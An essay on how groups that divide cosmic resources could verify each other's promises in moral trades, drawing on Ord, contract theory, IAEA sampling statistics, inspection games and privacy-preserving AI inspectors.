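# Verifying how another party uses its resource share after a moral trade

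## Moral trade after resources are divided, and what has to be checked

Toby Ord introduced the idea of moral trade in *Moral Trade* (2015), defining it as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". Each party thinks the exchange makes the world better or helps it better meet its own duties. Like other trade, it works only if both sides keep their promises. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification as the tools and procedures that give one party more confidence that the other is following the rules, usually by catching breaches. This definition fits moral trade equally well.

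Some philosophers expect groups with different values to divide very large stocks of resources, up to whole galaxies, and then trade promises about how each will use its share. Each group would want a way to tell whether the other had kept its promise. This would be harder than it is between neighbours, because each group would control its own resources far from the other, perhaps for millions of years.

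### Factual and counterfactual trust

In Ord's main example, two friends make a deal. Paul gives up meat, and Victoria starts giving 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about the suffering of farmed animals and had been giving about $100 a year to charities for the poor. Paul gives a tenth of his income to such charities, thinks that animals do not matter morally, and had been eating meat because it is a bit more convenient. Paul thinks a small sacrifice is well worth several hundred extra dollars a year for the poor, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. Either can end the deal at any time, and once a year they simply ask each other how it is going.

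The definition of moral trade excludes some deals that both sides consider morally good. If two charity directors swap a car for a website redesign, each may think the swap makes the world better, but they can trade because their needs differ, and they would do so even if they agreed on every moral question. A deal does count if only one side has moral reasons for it, as when Victoria pays a stranger to stop eating meat.

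Ord considers insufficient trust the major practical obstacle to such deals, which require two kinds of trust. Factual trust is confidence that the partner is doing what it agreed to do, for example that Paul has not gone back to eating meat. Counterfactual trust is confidence that the partner would not have done it without the deal. If Paul was about to become vegetarian anyway, Victoria gets nothing in return for her side of the deal. Shoppers have plenty of counterfactual trust in a greengrocer because they know he would not have given them the vegetables for free. Such trust is scarcer in moral trade, where even Paul may not know what he would otherwise have done. Inspecting a partner's conduct, however thoroughly, builds only factual trust. Counterfactual trust also requires a baseline, which is an estimate of what the partner would have done without the deal.

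### Shares of a very large stock

In Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill apply moral trade to the division of galaxies. Suppose most people hold fairly ordinary moral views that one well-run galaxy would nearly satisfy, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a familiar kind of utopia while the utilitarians took every other galaxy within reach. Each group would get a future close to the best possible by its own standards.

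That arrangement needs little checking beyond the border, since each group does as it likes with its own galaxies. Checking starts to matter when a group wants something to happen inside the other's share. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes two people who each control a galaxy. One cares about pleasure and the other about freedom, and each agrees to adjust the society in their own galaxy to give the other more of what the other values, while giving up little themselves. Such owners decide about places they will never visit, so most of what they get from the deal is moral satisfaction. If each owner's satisfaction rises in proportion to resources, a trade between two of them can at most double it, so a system of checks that takes a lot of resources could use up much of the benefit.

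Suppose two groups each hold 1,000 star systems. The welfare group wants as many happy minds as possible and no suffering ones. The nature group wants wild places left as they are, which Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect some groups to want. The two groups agree that the welfare group will leave 300 of its systems untouched, and that the nature group will spend at least 10% of its energy on happy minds and run no suffering minds anywhere in its share.

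The blog post *on owning galaxies* criticizes the belief that property rights will survive the arrival of AI far more capable than people, and attributes that belief to a lack of imagination. Verification is a problem only if groups keep control of their resources, and if the post is right, there may be no lasting shares to make promises about.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect trust to be less of an obstacle in such a future than it is now, because superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could enable "iron-clad contracts". MacAskill describes how these might work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). The parties would train an AI system to understand their treaty and aim to enforce it. They would give it the means to do so, for instance by building every police and military robot to obey the treaty. They would also store copies of the system in several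 places and periodically reload the original to check that its successors still have the same goals. Two countries that wanted such a treaty would also need a verifiable agreement that all the enforcing machines on both sides are loyal to it. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle, given future progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI system.

Even an iron-clad contract depends on verification. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that if a state builds machines to hold itself to a deal, the other side may find it hard to confirm what those machines do, so the original problem returns "one layer removed". Shifting the problem could still be worthwhile, because one enforcer design copied across a thousand systems might be far easier to examine than the systems themselves, provided the verifier can tell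 that the deployed copies match the one it examined. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* similarly makes large-scale bargaining conditional on technology that gives the parties justified trust in each other's promises while protecting their privacy. None of this technology exists yet in the form these proposals require.

### Buying something one never sees

A customer buying apples needs little factual trust, because the exchange takes a minute, both parties are present, and the customer soon finds out whether the apples are good. Ord points out that Victoria and Paul's deal, by contrast, goes on indefinitely, and neither is around when the other performs. Some moral trades have a definite end. Two legislators who exchange votes need to trust each other only until both have voted. In the 2000 and 2004 American presidential elections, websites such as Nader Trader and VotePair helped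 voters in safe and swing states swap votes. Those deals were over in a day, but because the ballot was secret, neither partner could see how the other had voted.

The apples also differ from Victoria's purchase because the buyer consumes them. Victoria pays for a benefit to animals, which cannot tell her whether they received it. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann addressed this kind of situation in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). A donor who pays a relief charity to feed people abroad cannot see whether the food arrived, and the intended recipients do not know what the donor paid for. An ordinary contract cannot protect a buyer who never learns of a breach, a problem Hansmann called contract failure. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* still treats it as the leading economic theory of why nonprofits exist. Hansmann also applied it to some paying customers, but *Another Theory of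 Nonprofit Corporations* argues that it properly covers only donors. The theory applies to moral trade even under that narrower reading, because each party is in the donor's position. The welfare group is paying for happy minds that it will never meet, in star systems it does not control, and if the nature group never creates them, there will be no recipients to report the breach.

Hansmann's remedy applies less well to moral trade. A nonprofit may not distribute its profits to those who run it, so its managers gain less by cheating the donor. The remedy is disputed even for charities. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than firms. In a moral trade, a ban on distributing profits does not address the motive to cheat at all, because the nature group does not want to get rich. It can use the energy it withholds from happy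 minds to protect wild places, which it sincerely believes is the better use.

The welfare group may be even more tempted to cheat. Ord observes in a footnote that under most forms of consequentialism, which judge acts by their results, it is wrong to keep one's side of a deal when nobody can enforce it and no reputation is at stake. A strictly consequentialist welfare group that was sure no one would ever check would therefore have a reason to break the deal and fill the 300 idle systems with happy lives. Partners with a rigid rule against lying and promise-breaking are safer in this respect.

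Ord's suggestions start with occasional check-ups. Without them, the parties face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both would rather both keep the deal than both cheat. If they can check on each other and end the deal when they find a breach, each has a reason to comply as long as it expects enough further rounds. Deposits that a cheat would forfeit add to the incentive, and a large enough deposit can make up for a low chance of detection, but not for a zero chance. Receipts for Victoria's donations are easy to ask for, but the equivalent evidence for 1,000 star systems depends on exactly what the partner has promised.

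### Site, quota and ban promises

The example includes different kinds of promises, and each kind needs different evidence to show whether it was kept. A site promise concerns named places. A quota promise commits at least a stated fraction of the whole share to an agreed use. A ban promise forbids something everywhere in the share.

| Promise | Kind | What would refute it | What would prove it |
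|---|---|---|---|
| The welfare group leaves 300 listed systems untouched | Site | Signs of use in one listed system | Inspection of all 300 |
| The nature group spends at least 10% of its energy on happy minds | Quota | Evidence that more than 90% went to other things | Enough confirmed spending, together with an upper limit on total energy |
| The nature group runs no suffering minds in its share | Ban | One suffering mind | A search of the entire share |

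The site promise is the most convenient for the verifier, as long as it lists the systems to be spared. If the welfare group had promised to spare "300 systems" without naming them, it could point at any moment to whichever 300 it had not yet reached. With a list, the nature group can ignore the other 700 systems. Mining and construction also leave lasting marks, so an inspector who arrives a thousand years late can still find a dismantled planet. Entering an untouched system would disturb it, so the parties would need either to allow inspection visits or to observe from outside.

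Let *H* be the energy that the nature group spends on happy minds and *E* be all the energy it has. The group has promised that *H*/*E* ≥ 0.10. A verifier will rarely know either number exactly. To prove compliance, it must show that the lowest credible value of *H* divided by the highest credible value of *E* is at least 0.10. To prove a breach, it must show that the highest credible *H* divided by the lowest credible *E* is below 0.10. Suppose the total is 1,000 units, and the verifier has confirmed that 90 went to happy minds but cannot tell how another 50 were used. The share is then between 9% and 14%, so the verifier can prove neither compliance nor a breach. If the total might be as high as 1,100, the nature group has to show 110 units of spending on happy minds to prove compliance. It can choose which happy minds to show and stop when it has shown enough, so it does not have to open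 everything to inspection.

The welfare group has no such choice with the ban. Even if 999 of the 1,000 systems are clean, a single computer in the last one could be running a mind in agony. That would take only a tiny part of the share's energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while the Sun puts out about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. If all 1,000 stars were like the Sun and the nature group captured all their light, an energy audit accurate to 1% would be good enough for most disputes about the quota, but the unexplained 1% could power some 2 × 10²⁶ minds that each use as much power as a human brain. A later search may also find nothing once somebody has wiped the computer, so proving compliance with the ban requires covering every period as well as every place. Partial coverage can only make a breach improbable, which may be the most the welfare group can hope for.

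The kinds of promise also differ in whether a breach can be repaired once it is discovered. A nature group that has fallen short on its quota can make up the difference next century, but nobody can make a wilderness never have been used, or undo suffering. For those promises, a later check is useful only if expecting it changes how the partner behaves.

If all the systems are alike, and the nature group would have made no happy minds without the deal, the welfare group gives up 300 systems' worth of happy minds and gets 100 systems' worth back. It comes out behind unless it values the ban more than 200 systems' worth of happy minds. That is quite possible, since many moral views give bad things more weight than good ones, as Forethought notes in discussing threats. The welfare group could also improve the terms by listing its dimmest stars. But in this example, most of what it gives up is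 in exchange for the ban, which is the hardest promise to prove.

### Vague terms and stand-in measures

An inspector with access to every computer in the nature group's share would still need to know what to look for. People could disagree about what "untouched", "energy", "happy" and "suffering" mean.

Contract lawyers deal with this problem constantly. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, compare an order for a widget that weighs ten pounds with an order for a widget of "merchantable quality". In a dispute over the first, the court only has to decide whose evidence about the weight to believe. In a dispute over the second, it must first choose which signs of quality count, and weight is only one possibility. Both contracts end up relying on a measurable stand-in, which Scott and Triantis call a proxy. With a precise term, the parties choose the proxy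 before they sign, while a vague term leaves the choice to the court, which has the benefit of hindsight and only has to choose if a dispute arises. Scott and Triantis conclude that precise terms suit matters where the best proxy is unlikely to change with events, and vague terms suit matters where it may.

By that test, the groups should be precise about "untouched", and certainly about "energy". They could agree, say, that no machinery will come within a light-year of an untouched star. A nature group that leaves 950 of its 1,000 systems wild captures the output of only 50 stars. If "its energy" means what it captures, it owes happy minds the output of five stars. If the phrase means all the starlight in its share, it owes the output of a hundred. The groups can easily settle this twentyfold difference before anyone signs.

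The parties may also disagree about what counts as "suffering". Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even two people who both accept classical utilitarianism could disagree about what wellbeing is and about which brains or other physical structures produce it. A welfare group and a nature group start much further apart. If the nature group seeds a planet with animals, and lions there eat gazelles, the nature group may regard that as nature taking its course, while the welfare group may regard the gazelles as the kind of suffering minds it paid to prevent. Knowledge about minds will also change over the life of the deal, so any list of forbidden mental states that the parties draw up at the start will become outdated.

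They will still need a proxy, and a partner can satisfy a proxy while defeating its purpose. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention the possibility of designing digital beings that never complain, whatever their treatment. If inspectors rely on what the minds report, a share full of such beings would pass. The quota has a similar flaw because it measures the energy used rather than what the energy produces. The nature group could spend its 10% on a handful of contented minds housed in very wasteful computers. Economists have long known about this kind of problem. Scott and Triantis cite the view that parties who cannot prove quality to a court will base their contract on something else, such as sales volume, and a seller can then pursue volume at the expense of quality.

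Certificates have the same weakness. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) considers a market in which a coarse label marks goods as authentic or fraudulent. Once AI systems can produce attestations good enough to get fraudulent goods labeled authentic, the label no longer separates the two, and both sell at the same price. A certificate that a star system is free of suffering would become uninformative in the same way if the prover learned to fake the evidence the certifier looks for.

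The other course is to leave the term vague and agree on who will interpret it. For bets on open moral questions, Forethought suggests an AI arbiter. The parties choose a model from a developer they both roughly trust, agree in advance how to word the question and when to ask it, and require the model to pass agreed tests of fairness and rigour. They then haggle over the choice of model and the phrasing instead. For the ban, combining a precise list with a vague term looks more promising than using either alone, and Scott and Triantis find that commercial contracts usually combine the two. Inspectors would know from a list of clear cases what to search for, and an arbiter applying a general clause against suffering would catch at least some of the designs built to evade the list.

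Like-minded partners would not need much of this drafting. Eggleston (2024), in *Nonprofits and the Scope of Government*, argues that a government can benefit from hiring a nonprofit that shares its mission, because the shared mission is a credible sign that the nonprofit will keep to the spirit of the contract in situations nobody foresaw. Parties to a moral trade cannot count on a shared mission, since they could trade only because their values differed. The nature group has no reason of its own to care whether the minds it creates are happy in the sense the welfare group meant.

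## How many sites a random inspection must visit

Checking every computer in the nature group's 1,000 systems would cost the welfare group a great deal, so it would probably visit some systems and judge the rest by what it found there. It would have to choose which systems to visit at random, because if the nature group could guess which were next, it would follow the agreement in those and violate it elsewhere.

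Suppose that a fraction *f* of the sites is in breach, and that an inspector who visits a bad site always recognises it. One randomly chosen site is clean with probability 1 − *f*. In a very large share, a few visits barely change the mix of the sites that remain, so *n* random sites are all clean with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

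If 1% of the sites are in breach, 100 visits have a 63% chance of finding a violation, 299 have a 95% chance, and 459 have a 99% chance. If a fraction *f* of the sites are in breach, 95% detection takes roughly 3/*f* visits, so violations a tenth as common take about ten times as many visits. The prover cannot avoid detection more often by clustering its violations or putting them in the most remote sites, because the inspector's draw gives every site the same chance of a visit.

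The formula does not include the size of the share. Size makes some difference when the share is small, because each clean site the inspector visits leaves a higher proportion of bad sites among those not yet visited. The table accounts for this.

| Systems in the share or list | Systems in breach | Visits for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 189 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 |
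| 1 billion | 10 million | 299 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 950 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 950 million |

If 1% of systems are in breach, an inspector needs only 41 more visits to be fairly confident of finding one among a billion systems than among a thousand. But more breaches can go undetected in the larger share. After 299 visits that find no breach, the welfare group can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the systems are in breach. In a share of a billion, that could still be several million systems.

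Random sampling works poorly when violations are rare. If only one of 1,000 systems contains a violation, *n* visits find it with probability *n*/1,000, so a 95% chance of finding it takes 950 visits, and the welfare group might as well visit them all. A nature group could choose to break the ban in a single system, and the violation could still be large because minds need so little power.

If the welfare group has used 30 of the 300 systems it promised to spare, 28 random visits give the nature group a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If it has used only three, the nature group needs 189 visits for the same chance.

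Sampling works best for checking the quota, because the verifier needs to estimate an average and doesn't have to find exceptions. The inspector should sample random units of energy rather than random systems, and check what each unit powered, since one system may use a million times as much energy as another. If 12% of the energy goes to happy minds, 900 draws will usually give an estimate between 10% and 14%, however large the party's resource share is.

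### Missed violations and false alarms

Inspectors sometimes visit a bad site and notice nothing. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, allows for this by combining two probabilities. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines the selection probability as the chance that the sample includes a defective item, and the identification probability as the chance that the measurement then shows the defect. If an inspector recognises a bad site with probability *s*, the chance of detecting at least one breach becomes 1 − (1 − *fs*)ⁿ. If 1% of sites are in breach and inspectors miss half of the bad sites they visit, a 95% chance of detection takes 598 visits instead of 299.

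The effect is worse when there is only one bad system. If inspectors recognise a violation 90% of the time, visiting each of the 1,000 systems once gives only a 90% chance of catching it. To improve those odds, the welfare group would have to visit again, which helps only if the inspectors do not repeat their mistake. The IAEA distinguishes random errors, which tend to cancel out over repeated measurements, from systematic errors, which do not. For example, an inspector who does not know that a certain kind of mind can suffer will miss that suffering on every visit.

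Inspectors can also see a violation where there is none. Suppose this happens on 1% of visits to clean sites, a rate that the IAEA gives as typical for its statistical tests. An honest nature group that receives 299 visits can then expect about three false accusations, and its chance of facing at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹, or 95%. The chance of finding a real violation when 1% of the sites are bad is the same, so the welfare group learns very little from knowing only that inspectors reported a violation. To keep the chance of any false accusation over 299 visits below 5%, inspectors would have to make no more than about one error in 5,800 visits to clean sites.

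A follow-up check takes fewer resources than an inspection that accurate. If a second, independent test also has a 1% false-alarm rate, and the inspectors accuse the nature group only when both tests indicate a violation, the expected number of false accusations falls from three to 0.03. But the second test will miss some real violations that the first one detected.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what follows it. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, note that medical and biological researchers fix the false-alarm rate by convention, but in nuclear safeguards a false alarm can have serious consequences for both sides, so the analysis has to account for those consequences. In a moral trade, a false accusation could make an honest partner lose its deposit or end a deal that both groups valued. The welfare group should be especially careful to avoid false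 accusations if the penalty for creating suffering minds is very large, as it may need to be to deter cheating.

### How nuclear inspectors choose a sample size

The IAEA faces much the same problem as the welfare group when it inspects stores of nuclear material. Its inspectors cannot measure every container of plutonium, and a state that wants to hide a diversion will try to take material from the containers they skip. The agency first defines how much missing material would matter. This "significant quantity" is roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out that a state could make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

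This amount determines how many containers a cheat would have to empty. Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers with 0.8 kilograms of plutonium in each. Diverting 8 kilograms means emptying at least ten of them. The IAEA estimates the sample size as

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*)),

where *N* is the number of containers, *D* is the smallest number that a cheat must empty, and *β* is the accepted chance of missing the diversion. With *β* at 5%, this gives 259 containers, one more than the exact answer. If each container held 8 kilograms, one would be enough for a bomb and the sample would rise to 950.

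The agency often accepts less than a 95% chance of detection. It commonly uses 20%, 50% or 90%, which would mean checking 23, 67 or 206 containers at the store with the smaller ones.

The IAEA also decides how quickly inspectors must be able to detect a diversion, based on how long it estimates a state would need to turn the diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

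The groups in the moral trade could use this approach for the site promise. They might agree that three used systems out of 300 is the smallest breach worth detecting, and schedule visits based on how long it takes to build the machinery for dismantling a planet. An inspector who arrived during construction could still save the system. The ban has no comparable threshold, since one suffering mind breaks it and the harm starts as soon as that mind exists. The parties could agree to treat some amount of suffering as significant when choosing a sample, but the welfare group would then have to accept that smaller breaches would probably go undetected.

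### When cheating does not pay

A sample that is too small to give the welfare group much confidence may still be large enough to make cheating a bad bet. Suppose that cheating gains the prover *g* if nobody finds out and costs it *L* if somebody does, both compared with keeping the promise. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* on average. This is zero or less when

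*p* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *L*).

The inspector needs a 50% chance of catching the prover if the prover would lose as much when caught as it hoped to gain, but only a 10% chance if it would lose nine times as much. With the larger penalty, visiting 100 of the nature group's 1,000 systems could deter the group from breaking the ban in a single system, although the inspector would probably miss the breach if it happened.

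The same reasoning works for the 300 spared systems. If the welfare group fills one listed system with happy minds, the nature group has a 28/300 chance, or about 9%, of catching it in 28 visits, so a deposit of ten systems is enough to make the attempt unprofitable. That deposit also deters larger breaches, provided the welfare group forfeits its gains if caught, because its chance of avoiding detection entirely shrinks quickly as it uses more systems.

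That proviso may not hold, because happy lives already lived remain a gain for the welfare group whatever happens to the system later. If the group keeps its gains even when caught, a fixed deposit of eleven systems still deters it from using one system but not from using 30, since it would gain 30 systems' worth of happy lives and lose at most eleven systems. The penalty then has to grow with the number of violations. A forfeit of eleven systems for each violation found would be enough, because the inspectors would find about 9% of the violations on average.

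Choosing how many sites to visit requires a rough estimate of what cheating is worth to the other side. Avenhaus and Krieger describe a dispute at the IAEA over whether the same required probability of detection could apply to several states with different incentives. They agree with the statistician Carl Bennett, who said that the administrators were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". In a moral trade, *g* depends on how strongly the partner holds its values, which the partner has an incentive to understate.

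Deterrence also does nothing to prevent unintended violations. If the nature group sincerely believes that a certain insect cannot suffer, no deposit will stop it from breeding the insect by the trillion. Such mistakes have to be detected, and when they are rare, random inspections are as likely to miss them as they are to miss equally rare deliberate violations.

### Why some cheating remains

The deterrence condition assumes that the inspector makes the visits. But an inspector who pays for each visit would rather skip it if the other side will comply anyway, and the other side knows this. Game theorists model this as an inspection game. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Dresher (1962) analysed how to spread a limited number of inspections over a fixed period or series of events, such as seismic events that might be secret nuclear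 tests. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, describe the same contest as one between a customs inspector and a smuggler.

A version with one system and one period is enough to show the difficulty. In this example, the welfare group loses 1 unit if it makes a visit, 12 if it misses a breach, and 2 if it catches one, in addition to the 1 for the visit. The nature group gains 1 from an undetected breach and loses 4 if the inspectors catch it. Each cell gives the welfare group's result first.

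| | Nature group complies | Nature group cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Welfare group visits** | −1, 0 | −3, −4 |
| **Welfare group stays away** | 0, 0 | −12, +1 |

If the nature group is sure to comply, the welfare group does better not to visit. But if the welfare group is sure not to visit, the nature group does better to cheat. The welfare group should then visit, and the nature group should then comply. Since no pair of fixed choices is stable, the only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each group chooses at random and neither can gain by changing its probabilities.

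The welfare group visits with probability 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, the same rate the deterrence condition gives. At that rate, the nature group does equally well whether it cheats or complies. The nature group cheats 10% of the time. A visit wastes 1 unit when the nature group is honest and saves 9 when it cheats, so at that rate of cheating the welfare group does equally well whether or not it visits. If the nature group cheated less, the welfare group would stop visiting. On average, the welfare group loses 1.2 units.

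The cheating rate therefore depends only on the inspector's costs and benefits. If the parties raise the nature group's loss from 4 to 9, the welfare group visits half as often and the nature group cheats as much as before. But cutting the cost of a visit to a tenth of a unit lowers the cheating rate from 10% to 1%. Groups that cannot commit to a schedule would therefore reduce cheating more by making visits cheaper than by making penalties heavier.

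### Announcing the odds in advance

The result changes if the inspector can announce a strategy and commit itself to it. Michael Maschler showed this for Dresher's problem in 1966, and *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys later work on this approach, called leadership. In the example, the welfare group announces that it will visit with a probability just above 20% but keeps the dates secret. The nature group now does slightly better by complying, so it complies every time. The welfare group makes about as many visits as before, but its average loss falls from 1.2 units to 0.2.

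The announcement has to be binding because the visits will look pointless once the nature group complies every time. Each visit then costs 1 unit and finds nothing, so a welfare group that judges acts only by their results will want to skip the next one. If the nature group expects that, the parties are back in the mixed equilibrium. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes Maschler's solution as a "roulette wheel", a random device that decides whether a visit takes place and whose odds the other side can check. The prover cannot do the same, because announcing that it will cheat 10% of the time would contradict its promise to comply.

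Commitment is less effective if the prover can see the inspector running out of visits. Suppose the welfare group can make only one visit in three centuries, and the nature group plans at most one breach and would lose as much if caught as it would gain if it succeeded. In von Stengel's solution, the visit should come in the first century with probability 25%, the second with 25%, and the third with 50%. The nature group complies until it has seen the visit, then cheats in the next century if there is one. The visit comes before the third century half the time, so the breach succeeds half the time. The groups could avoid this problem by agreeing on a schedule with no last visit, in which each century has the same probability of a visit, whatever happened in the century before.

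Time also matters if the benefit of cheating grows the longer it continues. Avenhaus and Krieger analyse a case in which a full check at the end of four periods always reveals any breach, and the inspector can add one surprise visit at the end of the first, second or third. The cheater gains a fixed amount for each period before detection and then pays a penalty. Without the surprise visit, the penalty must exceed four periods' gain to deter a breach that starts at once. If the inspector chooses among the three dates with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, the average time to detection is at most 11/6 periods, whenever the cheating starts, so a penalty of just under two periods' gain is enough. These probabilities are also the right ones if the penalty is too small to deter cheating, so the inspector can use them without knowing what cheating is worth to the other side.

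### What sampling depends on

The formulas hold only if the inspector has a complete list of sites. If the nature group keeps an eleventh planet out of its records, no number of visits to the listed planets will reveal it. The groups therefore need some other way to check that the list is complete.

The inspector must also be free to visit any site the random draw selects. Suppose the nature group declares 50 of its 1,000 systems sacred and closes them to visitors. If it meant to cheat, it would do so in those 50, and the welfare group could visit all the other 950 without detecting the violation.

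Finally, the prover must have no time to remove evidence of cheating before inspectors arrive. Under the standard agreements, the IAEA gives a state at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a site with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, though it may make some visits without notice. It also guards against borrowing, in which a state covers a shortage in one store with material from another during an inspection. Inspectors can respond by visiting both stores at once. The nature group could cheat more easily, because it could copy a suffering mind to a system that the inspectors had just left and wipe the original.

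At some nuclear fuel plants, the operator files its operating data in an electronic mailbox in near real time, and inspectors arrive at random on short notice to check the plant against the filing. The nature group could likewise file a running account of what each computer was doing before anyone randomly chose the next system to visit. If the group then wiped a computer, inspectors could find that it no longer matched the account, unless the account had been false from the start.

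## AI inspectors that report only a verdict

An inspector who could visit any of the nature group's systems and look at every computer there would learn whether the group was keeping its promises, but would also see its defences, its unpublished science and the private lives of its people. The nature group might therefore refuse such visits even if it had kept every promise, and the welfare group would have no way to tell whether the group was hiding a broken promise.

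An AI inspector could avoid this problem, because the groups can limit what it passes on and erase it afterwards. The welfare group would learn only one agreed word about each system. AI inspectors would also reduce the need for sampling. Copying a program costs little, so the welfare group could send a copy to each of the 1,000 systems, and the nature group could no longer hide a single bad system among those left uninspected. But identical copies would all make the same mistakes.

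### One inspection from start to finish

Suppose the welfare group wants to check one system for suffering minds. An inspection could go as follows.

1. The two groups agree on an AI model, down to the exact version, and on the question it will answer, such as "Has any computer in this system run a suffering mind since the last inspection?" They also agree on a list of clear cases to guide it, the records and machines it may examine, and the answers it may give.
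2. The nature group loads the model onto a sealed computer in its own territory. The computer has no connection to the outside except a narrow channel for the answer. Both groups check that it holds the agreed model and the agreed question.
3. The nature group gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of every record it will be able to open. If the group later swaps a record for a cleaner one, the fingerprint will not match.
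4. The inspector reads the records, asks for any that seem to be missing, and queries the group's computers directly where the agreement allows it.
5. The inspector gives one of the agreed answers. A simple filter, separate from the model, blocks anything else.
6. The nature group cuts the power and wipes or destroys the sealed computer. The next inspection starts with a fresh copy.

Small working versions of most of these steps already exist. In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) built an AI auditor that answers true-or-false questions about private software without showing the software to the person asking. The blog post *Auditor in a box* presents a similar prototype, in which both parties sign a plan listing every input, step and output before anything runs.

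Both prototypes use a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a walled-off part of a processor whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. When a program starts there, the chip computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a built-in key, so someone far away can check which program is running. This process is called attestation. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that attestation helps only a verifier who knows what the attested program is. If nobody on the welfare group's side has examined the program, the signature shows only that some unknown program is running.

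The survey also says that an audit can be reused, since an AI inspector's finding about a program applies to any computer that can attest to running the same program. The nature group could have one design for a happy mind inspected and then run it everywhere. This would work less well for minds than for ordinary software, because a mind's welfare depends on what happens to it as well as on its design.

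Erasing the inspector can deprive the welfare group of evidence. In *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier lists erasure as an advantage of an AI go-between over a human one, who cannot unlearn a secret. A reader of the post asked how anyone would know that the deletion had happened. In the inspection above, the nature group could ensure this by melting the computer. But then the welfare group could not examine the computer for tampering, and it would lose the evidence of any breach the inspector had found. Rowstron's design partly solves this problem by having the auditor write a full log of what it read and how it reached its answer, encrypted so that only the prover can open it. An innocent nature group could open the log in front of a court, and refusing to open it would look suspicious.

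### Trusted Capable Model Environments

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, proposed a general form of this arrangement, called a Trusted Capable Model Environment. Their first example is a puzzle in which two people want to learn who is richer without revealing how much money they have. The two agree on a model and a prompt for comparing two numbers, and they restrict the input to numbers and the output to "first" or "second". Cryptographers solved this puzzle in the 1980s without AI, but their methods require a precisely defined calculation, and nobody has one for determining whether a mind is suffering.

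The environment must be stateless, meaning that the model keeps nothing from one use to the next. It then cannot carry a secret from one inspection into another, or treat someone differently because of an earlier visit. The environment must also control information flow by fixing in advance what data may enter, where they may go inside, and what may leave. Users must be able to verify that the right model, prompt and limits are in force. Finally, the model must be good enough at the task, and trustworthy enough, for everyone involved to accept its answer.

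Shumailov and colleagues illustrate the idea with a landlord who wants to know whether a business tenant has damaged the property. The landlord could find out by watching the tenant through cameras all day, but would also see everything else that happens there. Instead, the two agree on a model and a prompt instructing it to output "yes" only if the space is severely damaged. The model receives the camera recordings at the end of each day and can output only "yes" or "no". Both sides get a notice if the output is "yes", and otherwise the landlord sees nothing.

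The site promise has almost the same structure. The nature group wants to know whether anyone has built on the 300 listed systems, and the welfare group does not want to reveal every ship that passes near them. Cameras around each system could feed a model that reports only whether machinery has come too close. However, the groups should have the model send a regular "no" rather than send a notice only when it finds damage, because silence could also mean that the device has failed or that someone has switched it off.

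Shumailov and colleagues also imagine an ideal device with the model built directly into a chip. Users would X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints. The device's memory would lose everything when the power went off, and a metal cage would block radio signals. In early 2025, the enclaves on the leading AI chips did not guarantee that the memory stayed confidential or that the model kept nothing, so operators would have had to isolate the machines and switch them off between uses.

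Even an ideal device would offer weaker assurance than a cryptographic proof, because confidence in the device rests on judgements about how the model will behave rather than on well-studied mathematical problems. Shumailov and colleagues think part of this weakness is unavoidable, because a question in ordinary language has no exact mathematical meaning, so no one could prove the answer correct.

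### How much a verdict can reveal

The limit on answers allows the nature group to calculate the most that the welfare group could learn. One bit is the information in a single choice between two equally likely possibilities. If an inspector gives *n* answers and chooses each from *k* options, there are *k*ⁿ possible series of answers, so the series can carry at most

*n* × log₂ *k*

bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and 300 inspections with one such answer each reveal at most 300 bits. Rowstron's auditor has four possible answers (true, false, unsure and error), so each carries up to two bits, and a session of 40 questions reveals no more than 80.

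The actual amount is usually smaller. If the welfare group already expects 99% of the answers to be "no breach", each answer carries about 0.08 bits on average, or 24 bits over 300 inspections. The upper limit holds even if the model is faulty or disloyal, because a simple filter enforces it. The nature group therefore does not have to understand the model to know how much its answers could reveal.

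But 300 bits can hold a very valuable secret, such as an encryption key of a common 256-bit type. A verifier who could choose the questions freely could learn the key one bit at a time. Rowstron's cap of 80 bits is well below that, but it applies to a single session, and a long deal would have many. One yes-or-no answer a year from each of 1,000 systems would add up to a billion bits in a million years. Fixing the question in advance protects the nature group better than limiting the number of answers, since a thousand honest answers about suffering reveal nothing about encryption keys.

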